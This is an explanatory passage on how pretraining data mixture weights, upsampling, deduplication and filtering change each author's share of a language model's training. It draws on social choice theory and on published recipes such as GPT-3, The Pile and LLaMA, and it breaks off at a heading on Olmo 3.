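# How Data Mixing, Upsampling and Deduplication Reweight the Authors of a Language Model's Training Text

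## How mixing, repeating and deduplicating text change an author's share

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it gets better at guessing what comes next. They call this first and longest stage of training pretraining. In later stages, they use far less text to train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

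Most of a language model's training text comes from web pages, with books, encyclopedia articles, academic papers and computer code added. Millions of people wrote it. Developers usually process some sources several times and others only in part, delete copies, and discard text they judge to be poor. Each of these decisions changes each author's share of the training, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the change.

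### What training counts

A model takes in text as tokens. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as the smallest unit of a dataset. It may be a single character or longer, and in English it is usually a word or part of a word. Training sets typically hold 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and most draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages.

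At every token the model gives a probability to each possible continuation, and the text then supplies the right answer. The loss at that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is close to zero if the model was nearly sure, and large if the token came as a surprise. (Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is the average loss on an exponential scale.) Pretraining pushes the average down:

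loss = −(1/B) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here B is the training budget, the number of tokens that the whole run processes. The sum has one term for each token and no term for people. Still, nothing prevents us from sorting the terms by who wrote them, and the same sum then becomes

loss = Σ s_a × L_a

where L_a is the average loss on the text of author a, and s_a is the fraction of all processed tokens that a wrote, repeats included. That fraction is the author's share. It is exactly the weight that the author's text carries in the quantity that training reduces.

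If developers leave the available text as it is, an author's weight depends on how much they wrote and how often it was copied. Someone who wrote 100,000 words counts a hundred times as much as someone who wrote 1,000, and an agency report that forty newspapers ran counts forty times. Each source gets its volume share, the fraction of the available text that it contains. Albalak and colleagues describe this as weighting all data points equally, but it doesn't weight people equally. The resulting mixture can also be lopsided. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, puts unfiltered web text at 97.3% of such a mixture and Japanese at 3.5%. Developers therefore have good reasons to depart from volume shares, which were never a neutral standard.

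### Weights, exposure and share

To depart from it, developers sort the text into domains, which are groups of documents that each get one sampling weight, such as Wikipedia, books, or web pages on one topic. A domain's mixture weight is the fraction of training tokens that the run draws from it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write a mixture as a list of nonnegative weights that add up to one. The training software picks a domain at random according to the weights, then picks a passage from that domain, with every passage equally likely. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) gives the same rule as a formula. Because developers cut long documents into pieces of limited length, giving every passage an equal chance comes close to giving every token an equal chance.

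Exposure follows directly. If domain k has weight w_k and contains N_k tokens, then

exposure of domain k = w_k × B / N_k

A domain's exposure is the average number of times that the run processes a given piece of its text. An exposure of 1 is one full pass, or epoch. Upsampling a source means giving it more exposure than other text in the corpus. An exposure of 0.5 usually means that the run processes half of the documents once and skips the rest, so a single web page has a 50% chance of being processed.

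An author with n_ak tokens in domain k has

author's share = Σ w_k × n_ak / N_k

that is, the weight of each domain times the author's fraction of that domain, added up over all the domains where the author appears.

Only the first formula includes the budget B. Albalak and colleagues give a case where this matters. Developers choose weights in a test run of 50 billion tokens, in which a small domain gets exactly one epoch, and then keep those weights for a run of 1 trillion tokens. The model now trains on the small domain for 20 epochs, although its authors' share is unchanged.

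Under the second formula, share moves only between authors in the same domain as long as the weights stay fixed. If volunteers double the length of an encyclopedia, each earlier contributor's share falls by half and bloggers' shares don't change. Changing the weights moves share between whole domains, because the weights must add up to one and raising one means lowering another.

Real pipelines are more complicated than two-step sampling. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes web text in 24 topics where the best-scoring 5% of documents appear in several copies and the rest appear once. Passages within a topic therefore no longer have equal chances of being sampled. The formulas still apply if each band of quality scores counts as its own domain. They also cover the quality filter, a rule or classifier that removes or downsamples text judged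 to be poor, because a removed document simply has an exposure of zero.

### An invented corpus

The corpus in this table is invented. Its budget is 1,000 billion tokens, and its developers have already deduplicated the web text.

| Domain | Tokens available (billion) | Volume share | Mixture weight | Tokens processed (billion) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 900 | 90% | 82% | 820 | 0.91 |
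| Books | 95 | 9.5% | 15% | 150 | 1.6 |
| Encyclopedia | 5 | 0.5% | 3% | 30 | 6 |

The budget equals the size of the corpus, so sampling by volume would give every text an exposure of 1, and the last column shows each group's gain or loss against that default. Web writers lose 9%, book authors gain a little under 60%, and encyclopedia contributors count six times as much as their volume would warrant, even though the weights make the mixture look like overwhelmingly web text. A reader can't tell from the weights alone whether a weight of 3% is negligible, because that depends on the size of the domain.

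Other sampling rules would give the same people different exposures. Chen and colleagues describe uniform sampling, which gives every domain the same weight. In this invented example, each domain would get a third, and the encyclopedia's exposure would be about 67. Temperature sampling raises each volume share to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 it reproduces the volume shares, and as τ grows it approaches uniform sampling. With τ = 2, web text gets 71.5%, books 23.2% and the encyclopedia 5.3%, for exposures of about 0.8, 2.4 and 10.7. An engineer might well raise τ from 1 to 2 to keep training stable, and that would increase the encyclopedia contributor's exposure from 1 to nearly 11.

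The raw web text had 1,800 billion tokens, and half of them were duplicates. Some duplicate documents match another document exactly, while near-duplicates match almost word for word, such as a news story with a different headline. A deduplication method finds both kinds, commonly by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the documents. It then groups them into duplicate clusters and keeps one or a few documents from each cluster. The mixture weight of the web stays at 82%, so the run draws 820 billion tokens from the web with or without deduplication. Deduplication therefore raises the exposure of each surviving page from 820/1,800, or about 0.46, to 820/900, or about 0.91.

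Take three texts of 1,000 tokens each.

| Text | Tokens processed with copies kept | Tokens processed after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| An essay that stands on 50 websites | about 22,800 | 911 |
| A web page that nobody copied | about 456 | 911 |
| A passage in the encyclopedia | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Deduplication cuts the essayist's processed tokens by 96% and doubles those of the uncopied page's author. The two now count equally, whereas the essayist used to count fifty times as much. Deduplication removes text from the corpus without shortening the training run, so the tokens that used to go to the other 49 copies of the essay, and to duplicates of other pages, now go to the remaining text. In this corpus, deduplication multiplies an author's processed text by 2/c if their page stood on c sites, so an author breaks even with two copies and loses with more.

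*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports an argument by the makers of an earlier corpus that deduplication beyond the largest clusters may harm a model, because it artificially upsamples documents that are unique but poor. Much careful local history is never copied, and neither is much machine-made gibberish, so deduplication raises the share of both. The FineWeb2 team recorded the original size of each cluster so that it could later repeat some of the surviving documents. This step, called rehydration, restores part of the weight that copied documents lost.

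Whether deleting duplicate web pages changes the share of authors in other domains depends on how the developers set the weights. In the example the weights are fixed, so the encyclopedia passage stays at 6,000 tokens. If the developers had sampled by volume instead, books would have risen from 5% of the raw corpus to 9.5% of the deduplicated one, nearly doubling every novelist's share.

### Who counts as the author

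The formulas need a token count for each author but don't define "author", and the definition changes the result. If the author is the person who wrote the words, the essayist had 50,000 tokens in the raw web and 1,000 after deduplication. If the author is the publisher, fifty sites had 1,000 tokens each, and after deduplication one site has 1,000 and the other 49 have none. Which site keeps its copy can be random. Albalak and colleagues note that the developers of MassiveText, a well-known corpus, randomly dropped one document from each matching pair. The choice of site need not matter to the essayist, since the words are the same, but it might matter to a newspaper whose own report was dropped while a scraped copy was kept.

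When a ministry or company publishes text by hundreds of employees under one name, its share is the sum of theirs. That total is sensible for studying whose message the model processed, but wrong for studying individuals. On a shared page such as an encyclopedia article, the share is divided among the editors whose words remain, so an editor who spent years removing errors from other people's paragraphs gets no share for that work. A site that only copies text adds to the original writer's share as long as the copies stay in the corpus.

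Much web text carries no author's name, so you often can't tell the writer from the publisher by looking at the page. In those cases, the practical substitute is to count by website or source, which has the limits described in the essay.

### Share, exposure and influence

Share and exposure are accounting measures, and one can be high while the other is low. A blogger with 100,000 tokens on the invented web has an exposure of 0.91, so the run processes about 91,000 of them. A contributor who wrote 1,000 tokens of the encyclopedia has an exposure of 6, so the run processes 6,000. The blogger's share is about fifteen times the contributor's, even though the run processes each of the contributor's sentences more than six times as often on average.

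Influence, as distinct from share, is the measurable change that a text or an author causes in the trained model. The formulas above can't be used to calculate it; measuring it takes an experiment, or at least a test of a finished model. There are reasons to expect that influence won't simply follow share, and one is repetition. Albalak and colleagues cite two studies in which models were more likely to memorise a passage the more often it appeared in the training data, with a stronger effect in larger models. A model may therefore be more likely to memorise the contributor's text than the blogger's, even though the contributor has a smaller share. The blogger could well have more influence on the model's general habits of style or opinion.

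An author's influence also depends on what everybody else wrote. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. Two documents with almost no wording in common may change a capable model's parameters in the same direction, so that the second adds little to the first. An author who makes the same point as a thousand others can therefore keep a full share of the text through every round of deduplication and still have almost no separate effect on the model, though all of them together may have a large one.

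### In what sense the reweighting is hidden

Developers are open about reweighting text, and many technical reports describe it as a way to improve the model. Chen and colleagues define the goal of data mixing as finding the weights that minimise the trained model's loss on held-out text. Authors matter to that goal only to the extent that their writing lowers the loss.

Individual reports justify their choices in the same way. For *Command A* (2025), a model for business use, Cohere raised the proportion of educational web pages, downsampled pages that a classifier had scored as low in quality, and chose the final mixture by comparing smaller models, known as proxy models. The team behind *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, trained a separate model on each sufficiently large source for 28 billion tokens, gave more weight to the sources whose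 models did well, and aimed to repeat each source at most six times in a run of 1 trillion tokens. These reasons are sensible, and the methods probably do produce better models. But repeating a source also means counting the people who wrote it up to six times, and benchmark scores don't measure who those people are.

Outsiders cannot even begin to calculate an author's share for most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on, among other things, whether they disclose the size, languages and domains of their training data, and whether they provide enough access or detail for others to examine or rebuild it. The average score on these five items was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits are one reason companies disclose so little.

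The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not the weight given to each source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks most providers to name the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content, and to place the total amount of text in one of three very broad ranges. It does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources", and it lets providers keep the details of their curation confidential. Compliance has been slow. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five published summaries by 12 January 2026. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* listed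 GPT 5.6 Sol among the models without one.

A site owner who finds the site in such a summary learns that a developer collected a lot of it. How many times the run then processed those pages depends on w_k, B and N_k. It could be six times, once, or never, if a filter or a deduplication step had removed them. Outsiders can get all three values only from the few projects that release everything, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists in its guide for researchers as data, code, training logs and intermediate versions of the model.

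## Theory: what extra weight does to predictions, and how it compares with voting rules

An author's share determines how heavily their text counts in the loss. We can work out exactly how extra weight changes the finished model's predictions if we assume that the model can represent any pattern and that it trains on enough text to reach the lowest possible loss.

### The weighted average

Pick a context x, say the first half of a sentence, and a possible continuation y. Author a supplies a fraction s_a of the tokens. Write p_a(x) for the chance that a random point in a's text comes right after x, and p_a(y | x) for the chance that a then goes on with y. Over the whole run, x followed by y turns up with frequency

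Σ s_a × p_a(x) × p_a(y | x)

Because the loss is logarithmic, it is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies: if "yes" follows a question 74% of the time, a prediction of 74% costs less than one of 70% or 80%. So the best possible prediction is the frequency above divided by the frequency of x itself:

prediction(y | x) = Σ s_a × p_a(x) × p_a(y | x) / Σ s_a × p_a(x)

This is the average of the authors' continuations, each weighted by the author's share times the probability that this author would have written the context. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) derives the same expression for mixtures of data sources, and the algebra is the same for authors. If all authors are equally likely to produce the context, p_a(x) cancels and the weights are just the shares. Exposure doesn't appear in the formula, so in this idealised setting, six passes over a writer's 1,000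 tokens count the same as one pass over 6,000 tokens by someone who writes in exactly the same way.

Suppose two groups of residents write online about whether their town should close its main street to cars. Group A says "yes" 90% of the time and group B 10%. The table shows the ideal model's probability of "yes" when the groups have equal weight and when upsampling gives A four times B's weight.

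| The context is | Equal weights | Weights of 4 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times likelier to come from A | 86% | 89% |
| equally likely to come from either | 50% | 74% |
| 19 times likelier to come from B | 14% | 24% |
| 1,000 times likelier to come from B | 10.1% | 10.3% |

In the third row, with equal weights, the chance that A wrote the context is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so the prediction is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%. With the extra weight, the chance rises to 4/(4 + 19), about 17%, and the prediction to 24%. Whatever the context, a weight of 4 to 1 multiplies the odds that A is the writer by four. This raises the prediction by 24 percentage points when the context gives no clue to the writer, and by almost nothing when the clues are overwhelming.

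### From probabilities to answers

If the model answers by sampling at random from its probabilities, the result is the same as picking one author at random, using the weights in the formula, and letting that author answer. This also holds for whole paragraphs, because each word the model generates joins the context and shifts the odds, so a paragraph that opens in A's style will tend to continue in it.

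Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, calls such a rule a random dictatorship. It picks one voter by lot and gives that voter their way. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gets a better result by misreporting what they want. Their proof covers preferences that people state about a model's behaviour, and it assumes that those preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. The parallel with pretraining is only partial. A blogger gains nothing by misstating their views, since that only makes the result worse for them when they are picked. But unlike a voter, a blogger can raise their chance of being picked by writing more.

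Developers often lower a model's temperature, T, before sampling its answers. The model's probability for each option is raised to the power 1/T and rescaled, the same formula that temperature sampling applies to domains. At T = 0.5, a "yes" probability of 74% becomes 89%, and one of 24% becomes 9%. Near zero, the model always gives the most likely answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that sampling at such a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the people who produced the training data, provided that they all carry equal weight and face the same situations. They tested this by training models on chess games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, because the players' blunders cancelled out. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

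Cancelling out blunders improves chess play, but on a question of opinion the same mechanism removes the minority view from the answers. It also makes the answers change abruptly as the weights change. In the second row of the table, equal weights give a tie, and any extra weight for A makes the answer always "yes". In the third row, quadrupling A's weight doesn't change the answer, because 14% and 24% both produce "no".

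### Does a model that learns every author aggregate anything?

A sceptic could object that this averaging has no practical importance. On this view, a good model learns how Catholics write and how atheists write, infers from the context which of them is writing, and continues the text accordingly. Neither group outvotes the other, and adding copies of the catechism to the training data doesn't make the model's predictions of atheist writing any more religious.

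The last row of the table supports the sceptic, and real contexts can easily be that informative. If each sentence is twice as likely to come from B as from A, a ten-sentence passage is about 1,000 times as likely to come from B. The objection is therefore strong when a model is continuing a long, distinctive document.

It is much weaker for a short question. A person who types "Should the town close its main street to cars?" into a chatbot gives few clues about whose answer they want, so the weights determine most of the result. Context also usually identifies a type of author, and rarely one resident among thousands, so even a model that separates A from B perfectly still averages the people within each group according to their shares.

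The objection also assumes a model large enough to learn every source. A model that can't tell two contexts apart has to give both the same prediction, which at best is the average over them. If it misses the clue that points to B, it will predict 50% or 74% where the ideal model predicts 14% or 24%. In *MixMin*, Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) bound this kind of shortfall. They chose mixture weights by training a model on each source, using little compute, and averaging the outputs. They proved that the error from choosing weights this way shrinks as the model class gets closer to the ideal. In some of their experiments, the averaged models predicted much worse than one model retrained on the mixture, which suggests that the averaged models were far from ideal. The weights they produced were still good.

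Languages are a harder test for the sceptic. A few words are enough to identify a language, so its weight would hardly matter if weight mattered only where authorship was unclear. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on more than 100 languages, using different language weights, then fine-tuned and tested them on answering questions. Sampling by volume gave English 47.7% of the training and Bengali roughly 0.1%. When a more even mixture cut English to about 1% and raised Bengali to a similar level, the largest model's Bengali score rose from 83.8 to 89.5, while its English score fell from 79.1 to 78.1.

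So weight matters even when the context makes clear which group is writing, because a model needs enough text from a group to learn how that group writes. English lost surprisingly little, and Chung and colleagues think text in other languages helped make up for the loss. The ideal formula leaves out this help, because in it an author affects only the contexts they might have written. The formula works well for predicting which group prevails when several could be speaking, but it is a poor guide to how well a model of limited size learns each group.

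### Rules for volume

How much weight should a source get for being large? Some developers learn the weights by experiment, for instance with DoReMi, which tries to limit the worst domain's excess loss. The simpler rules need only a count of the text. They include proportional sampling, which keeps the volume shares, and the uniform and temperature sampling from the previous section. In symbols, temperature sampling gives a source i with volume share v_i the weight

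w_i = v_i^(1/τ) / Σ v_j^(1/τ)

The ratio between two languages' weights is therefore the ratio between their volumes of text, raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 3.33, a language with 100 times as much text gets about 4 times the weight, so each page in the smaller language gets about 25 times the exposure of a page in the larger one. At τ = 1.43, the larger language gets about 25 times the weight. Chen and colleagues list 1.43 as the setting for the multilingual models mBERT and mBART, and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. The developers of mmBERT raised τ during training, from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33.

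A temperature that restrains the biggest languages can give the smallest very high exposure. With τ = 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, Chung and colleagues found that the run repeated the smallest languages more than 100 times, which encourages memorisation and uses part of the budget on text the model has already processed. Their alternative, UniMax, sets a maximum number of passes, N. It goes through the sources from smallest to largest, each time dividing the remaining budget equally among the remaining sources. Each source gets its equal share unless that would mean more than N passes over it, in which case it gets exactly N passes.

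The invented corpus from the previous section has 5 billion tokens of encyclopedia, 95 billion of books and 900 billion of web text. Let N be 4, so that each source gets at most four passes. An equal third of the 1,000-billion-token budget is 333 billion, which is more than four passes over the encyclopedia, so the encyclopedia gets 20 billion. Half of the remaining 980 billion is 490 billion, which is more than four passes over the books, so the books get 380 billion. The web gets the last 600 billion, for an exposure of 0.67.

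Chung and colleagues published the sampling rates for their own corpus, with N set to 1:

| Language | Text (billion characters) | Proportional | Temperature, τ = 3.33 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 | 46.58% | 5.75% | 3.22% |
| Chinese | 556 | 1.93% | 2.21% | 3.22% |
| Hungarian | 185 | 0.64% | 1.59% | 3.22% |
| Bengali | 34 | 0.12% | 0.95% | 0.72% |
| Swahili | 4.1 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
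| Yoruba | 0.3 | under 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

UniMax spreads weight most evenly among the languages at the top of the table, but it gives Yoruba far less than temperature sampling does. The languages that gain most from it have plenty of text but used to get little weight because English took so much. Equal weight for languages still leaves individual writers with very unequal exposure. The rates in the table imply a budget of about 4.7 trillion characters, so under UniMax the run processes about one English page in 90, four Hungarian pages in five, and every Yoruba page once.

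Chung and colleagues regard a more even distribution across languages as more equitable, but they ask whether the language is the right unit and suggest trying rules that treat each speaker equally. They divided each language's rate in the training of mT5 by its share of the world's native speakers. By this measure, languages ranged from 7 times under-represented to more than 900 times over-represented, with European languages generally over-represented. The five most under-represented were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi. Of these, Chinese is one of the largest languages in the corpus by volume of text, and Yoruba is one of the smallest.

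Parliaments face a similar problem when they divide seats among regions of very different size. The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality, which gives a larger country at least as many seats as a smaller one, but fewer per inhabitant. Germany has about 150 times Malta's population and 16 times its seats (96 against 6). If we treat text as population and weight as seats, temperature sampling with τ above 1 satisfies both conditions, and a τ of about 1.8 would reproduce the seat ratio between Germany and Malta.

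The analogy breaks down in places. Seat counts follow population, whereas mixture weights follow the amount of text, which depends on who has internet access and time to write. The treaty also guarantees every country at least six seats, while UniMax caps the weight of the smallest sources.

A developer can split a domain with one line of code, whereas countries can't easily split in two to gain seats. Under uniform sampling, splitting a source into two halves roughly doubles its total weight if there are many other sources. At τ = 3.33, it multiplies the total by up to 1.6. Only proportional sampling leaves the total unchanged. Chung and colleagues' list includes six languages a second time in Latin script, so Russian in Latin letters has its own entry. That adds very little in their corpus, but splitting English into British and American would add a lot.

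### Rules for copies

Copying a document can get it counted twice, just as splitting a source can. Whether it should count twice depends on who made the copy. If fifty editors each decided to run an essay, the copies record fifty endorsements, and deleting 49 of them discards 49 people's judgement. If one operator posted the essay on fifty sites, 49 of the copies are repeat votes by the same person. Deduplication software compares only the text, so it treats both cases the same way.

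In voting theory, a rule is false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from taking part several times under different accounts. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that this matters for votes held over the internet and not for a show of hands in a meeting. Training on the raw web is far from false-name-proof. Deduplication blocks the crudest attempts, but a person who rewrites the same essay fifty times can still gain extra weight. No rule that looks only at text can be fully false-name-proof if it gives two independent writers who agree more weight than one, because one person can imitate two. A rule that did better would need to know who wrote each text.

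There is also a case for giving a duplicated text a weight somewhere between one and its full number of copies, as in the rehydration schedules covered later. Conitzer and colleagues discuss anonymity, the principle that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result, which rules out weighted votes. They suggest that AI developers might sometimes depart from this principle, for instance when some people's judgements depend on other people's. An editor who reprints an essay after seeing it on forty other sites is making that kind of judgement.

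Another idea from voting theory, independence of clones, sounds even closer to deduplication. Conitzer and colleagues explain it with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Then somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The two floors are clones, because every voter ranks them next to each other. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding a clone should never change whether some other option wins.

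The clones in that example are options on the ballot, and the number of voters stays the same. In a training corpus, 50 copies of an author's text multiply that author's share by nearly 50, so the copies act like extra voters. False-name-proofness therefore fits duplicate text more closely, even though the word "clone" suggests otherwise.

Independence of clones applies most naturally to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and software fits a score to each answer so that the scores predict their choices. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) points out that these scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the other answers in the dataset, so the ranking depends on which answers the dataset includes. Suppose people prefer a description of Paris about art to one about food in 75% of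 comparisons, and prefer one about romance to each of the others in 60%. Romance leads with an average of 60%, against 57.5% for art. Adding a second, nearly identical description of the food raises art's average to 63% and puts it in the lead, even though people's preferences are unchanged.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very close to an existing one gives the two almost the same score and barely changes any other score. They prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense. They propose weighting each answer by its uniqueness, which they measure as the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. On a square with answers at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added beside one of the answers weighted 0.375, the pair together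 gets 0.42, and the other two answers drop only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. They prove that a method with these weights is robust, provided that people's preferences change smoothly between similar answers and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

They also built a test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and acted as the annotators. Adding clones changed the topic that the standard method scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. Because they designed the test to expose the problem, it can't show how common the problem is.

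The general idea applies to pretraining, where each document in a crowded region of the text should count for less. Deduplication is an all-or-nothing version of this, giving full weight to one document in each cluster and none to the rest, and uniqueness weights would be a gradual version. The theorem doesn't apply, because it is about the stability of scores fitted to comparisons, which pretraining text doesn't contain. Merging copied pages may also erase the choices of the people who copied them, whereas annotators keep all their votes when cloned answers are merged.

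Uniqueness weights also would not protect an individual author. In the example of the square, the pair keeps its weight, but the near-copy gets 0.395 of it and the original drops from 0.375 to 0.025. The weights would also favour isolated documents of every kind, including the machine-made gibberish, discussed in the previous section, that already benefits from deduplication. The results also depend on how one measures distance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that the method replaces detecting duplicates with deciding when two answers count as close. Anyone who sets the matching threshold of a deduplication tool makes much the same decision.

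### Where pretraining enters the voting literature

Researchers who apply social choice theory to AI have written mostly about human feedback and very little about pretraining text. The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers methods that steer a model after pretraining. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews AI alignment under five themes, from the structure of feedback training to governance, and none of them is the weighting of a pretraining corpus. Conitzer and colleagues come closest, proposing in one sentence of their conclusion that social choice could help determine the data on which developers train AI systems.

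Still, the pretrained model has a place in the mathematics of feedback training. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of the usual method, which rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point:

final probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(β × score of y)

Here β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Training normally starts from the pretrained model after some further training on example answers, so feedback multiplies the odds from pretraining rather than replacing them. Suppose annotators somewhat prefer "no" on the main street question, and their scores cut the odds of "yes" to a third of their previous value. A model that began at 50% "yes", with the two groups weighted equally, ends at 25%, while one that began at 74% because its developers had upsampled group A ends at 49%.

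## Published training recipes and the weights they give each source

The 4 to 1 weight in the main street example is well within the range that real developers use. Some have published the size, mixture weight and exposure of every source in their training text. Dividing a source's exposure by that of ordinary web pages gives the number of web tokens that one token from that source was worth in the loss.

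### Reddit votes and GPT-3's table

OpenAI left much of the choice of GPT-2's training text to users of Reddit, a discussion site. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, were unhappy with the quality of Common Crawl, so they instead collected pages from Reddit links with at least 3 karma (roughly, votes for the link minus votes against). They treated this as a sign that other users found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". After deduplication and cleaning, 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents.

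A page with 3,000 karma on Reddit entered the corpus on the same terms as a page with 3, the minimum. Pages that nobody had posted on Reddit had an exposure of zero. So did Wikipedia, which Radford and colleagues removed because many tests of language models draw on it.

The next model, GPT-3, used five sources with different weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures for a run of 300 billion tokens. One of the sources, WebText2, is an enlarged version of the Reddit selection.

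| Source | Tokens available (billion) | Volume share | Mixture weight | Exposure | Web tokens that one token was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 | 1 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 | 7.7 |

(The WebText2 figures don't quite agree with each other. A weight of 22% would mean about 3.5 passes, not 2.9, and would make one of its tokens worth nearly 8 web tokens.)

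The developers favoured only one of the two book collections in the table, Books1. Books2 has the same weight but is more than four times as large. It made up 11% of the available text but only 8% of the training text. The run skipped more than half of it, and each of its tokens counted very slightly less than a web token. Brown and colleagues describe both collections only as internet-based books corpora, so novelists can't tell from the paper which one might include their work.

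The web pages in the table are those that remained after Brown and colleagues filtered Common Crawl by similarity to text they considered good. The filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3%. Web text's average exposure over the original crawl was therefore about 0.006, roughly 1/600 of Wikipedia's. Much of the discarded text was presumably spam and duplicates, but a careful writer's page also got zero exposure if the filter wrongly removed it.

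Brown and colleagues chose the weights to sample more often from the sources they viewed as higher in quality, and accepted a little overfitting in return.

### The Pile and the first LLaMA

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) followed the same principle in *The Pile*, a public corpus of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources. They assigned each source 1 to 3 passes. Web pages got 1, so the last column of this selection also shows how heavily each source's tokens were weighted relative to web tokens.

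| Source | Size (GiB) | Volume share | Mixture weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 27.5% | 18.1% | 1.0 |
| Biomedical articles (PubMed Central) | 90 | 10.9% | 14.4% | 2.0 |
| Books3 | 101 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 1.5 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 63 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| Research preprints | 56 | 6.8% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| Code from GitHub | 95 | 11.5% | 7.6% | 1.0 |
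| US court opinions | 51 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 1.5 |
| Books from before 1919 (Project Gutenberg) | 11 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| English Wikipedia | 6 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| Emails of Enron employees | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

The average over the whole corpus was 1.52 passes, so modern books and court opinions, with 1.5 passes, roughly kept their share by volume. They gained on web pages and lost ground to almost every other source. Web writers and programmers lost about a third of their share. Each word in a novel published before 1919 counted two thirds more than a word in Books3, and each word in an office email from the energy company Enron counted twice as much as a word on a web page.

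High exposure doesn't guarantee a large share for a document. The average Wikipedia article in The Pile is only 1.1 kibibytes long, so three passes over it come to 3.3, still less than one pass over the average web page, at 4.3. The average volume in Books3 has 538 kibibytes and counted about 190 times as much as the average web page. (DoReMi, which the section on learned mixtures covers, produced very different weights for the same corpus.)

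Meta's first LLaMA models departed less from volume. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, list the exposures for a run of 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Source | Size on disk (GB) | Mixture weight | Exposure | Web tokens that one token was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3,300 | 67% | 1.10 | 1 |
| C4, another selection from Common Crawl | 783 | 15% | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| GitHub | 328 | 4.5% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
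| Wikipedia | 83 | 4.5% | 2.45 | 2.2 |
| Books | 85 | 4.5% | 2.23 | 2.0 |
| Research preprints | 92 | 2.5% | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 78 | 2% | 1.03 | 0.94 |

The two smaller LLaMA models used the same weights but stopped at 1 trillion tokens, so their training made nearly 30% fewer passes over each source, with 1.75 for Wikipedia and 1.6 for books.

The table doesn't show all of the reweighting in this recipe. Touvron and colleagues added C4 because a second, differently processed selection of web pages improved the model, and they mention no deduplication between the two. A page in both would have had an exposure of about 2.2, as much as a book. They also trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded pages it didn't classify as references. Wikipedia's editors therefore indirectly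 influenced which web pages were kept, and their own articles also received extra weight. Only 20 language editions received that weight, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, so this source included no text from the Arabic, Chinese or Hindi editions.

### Olmo 3: from favoured sources to favoured pages

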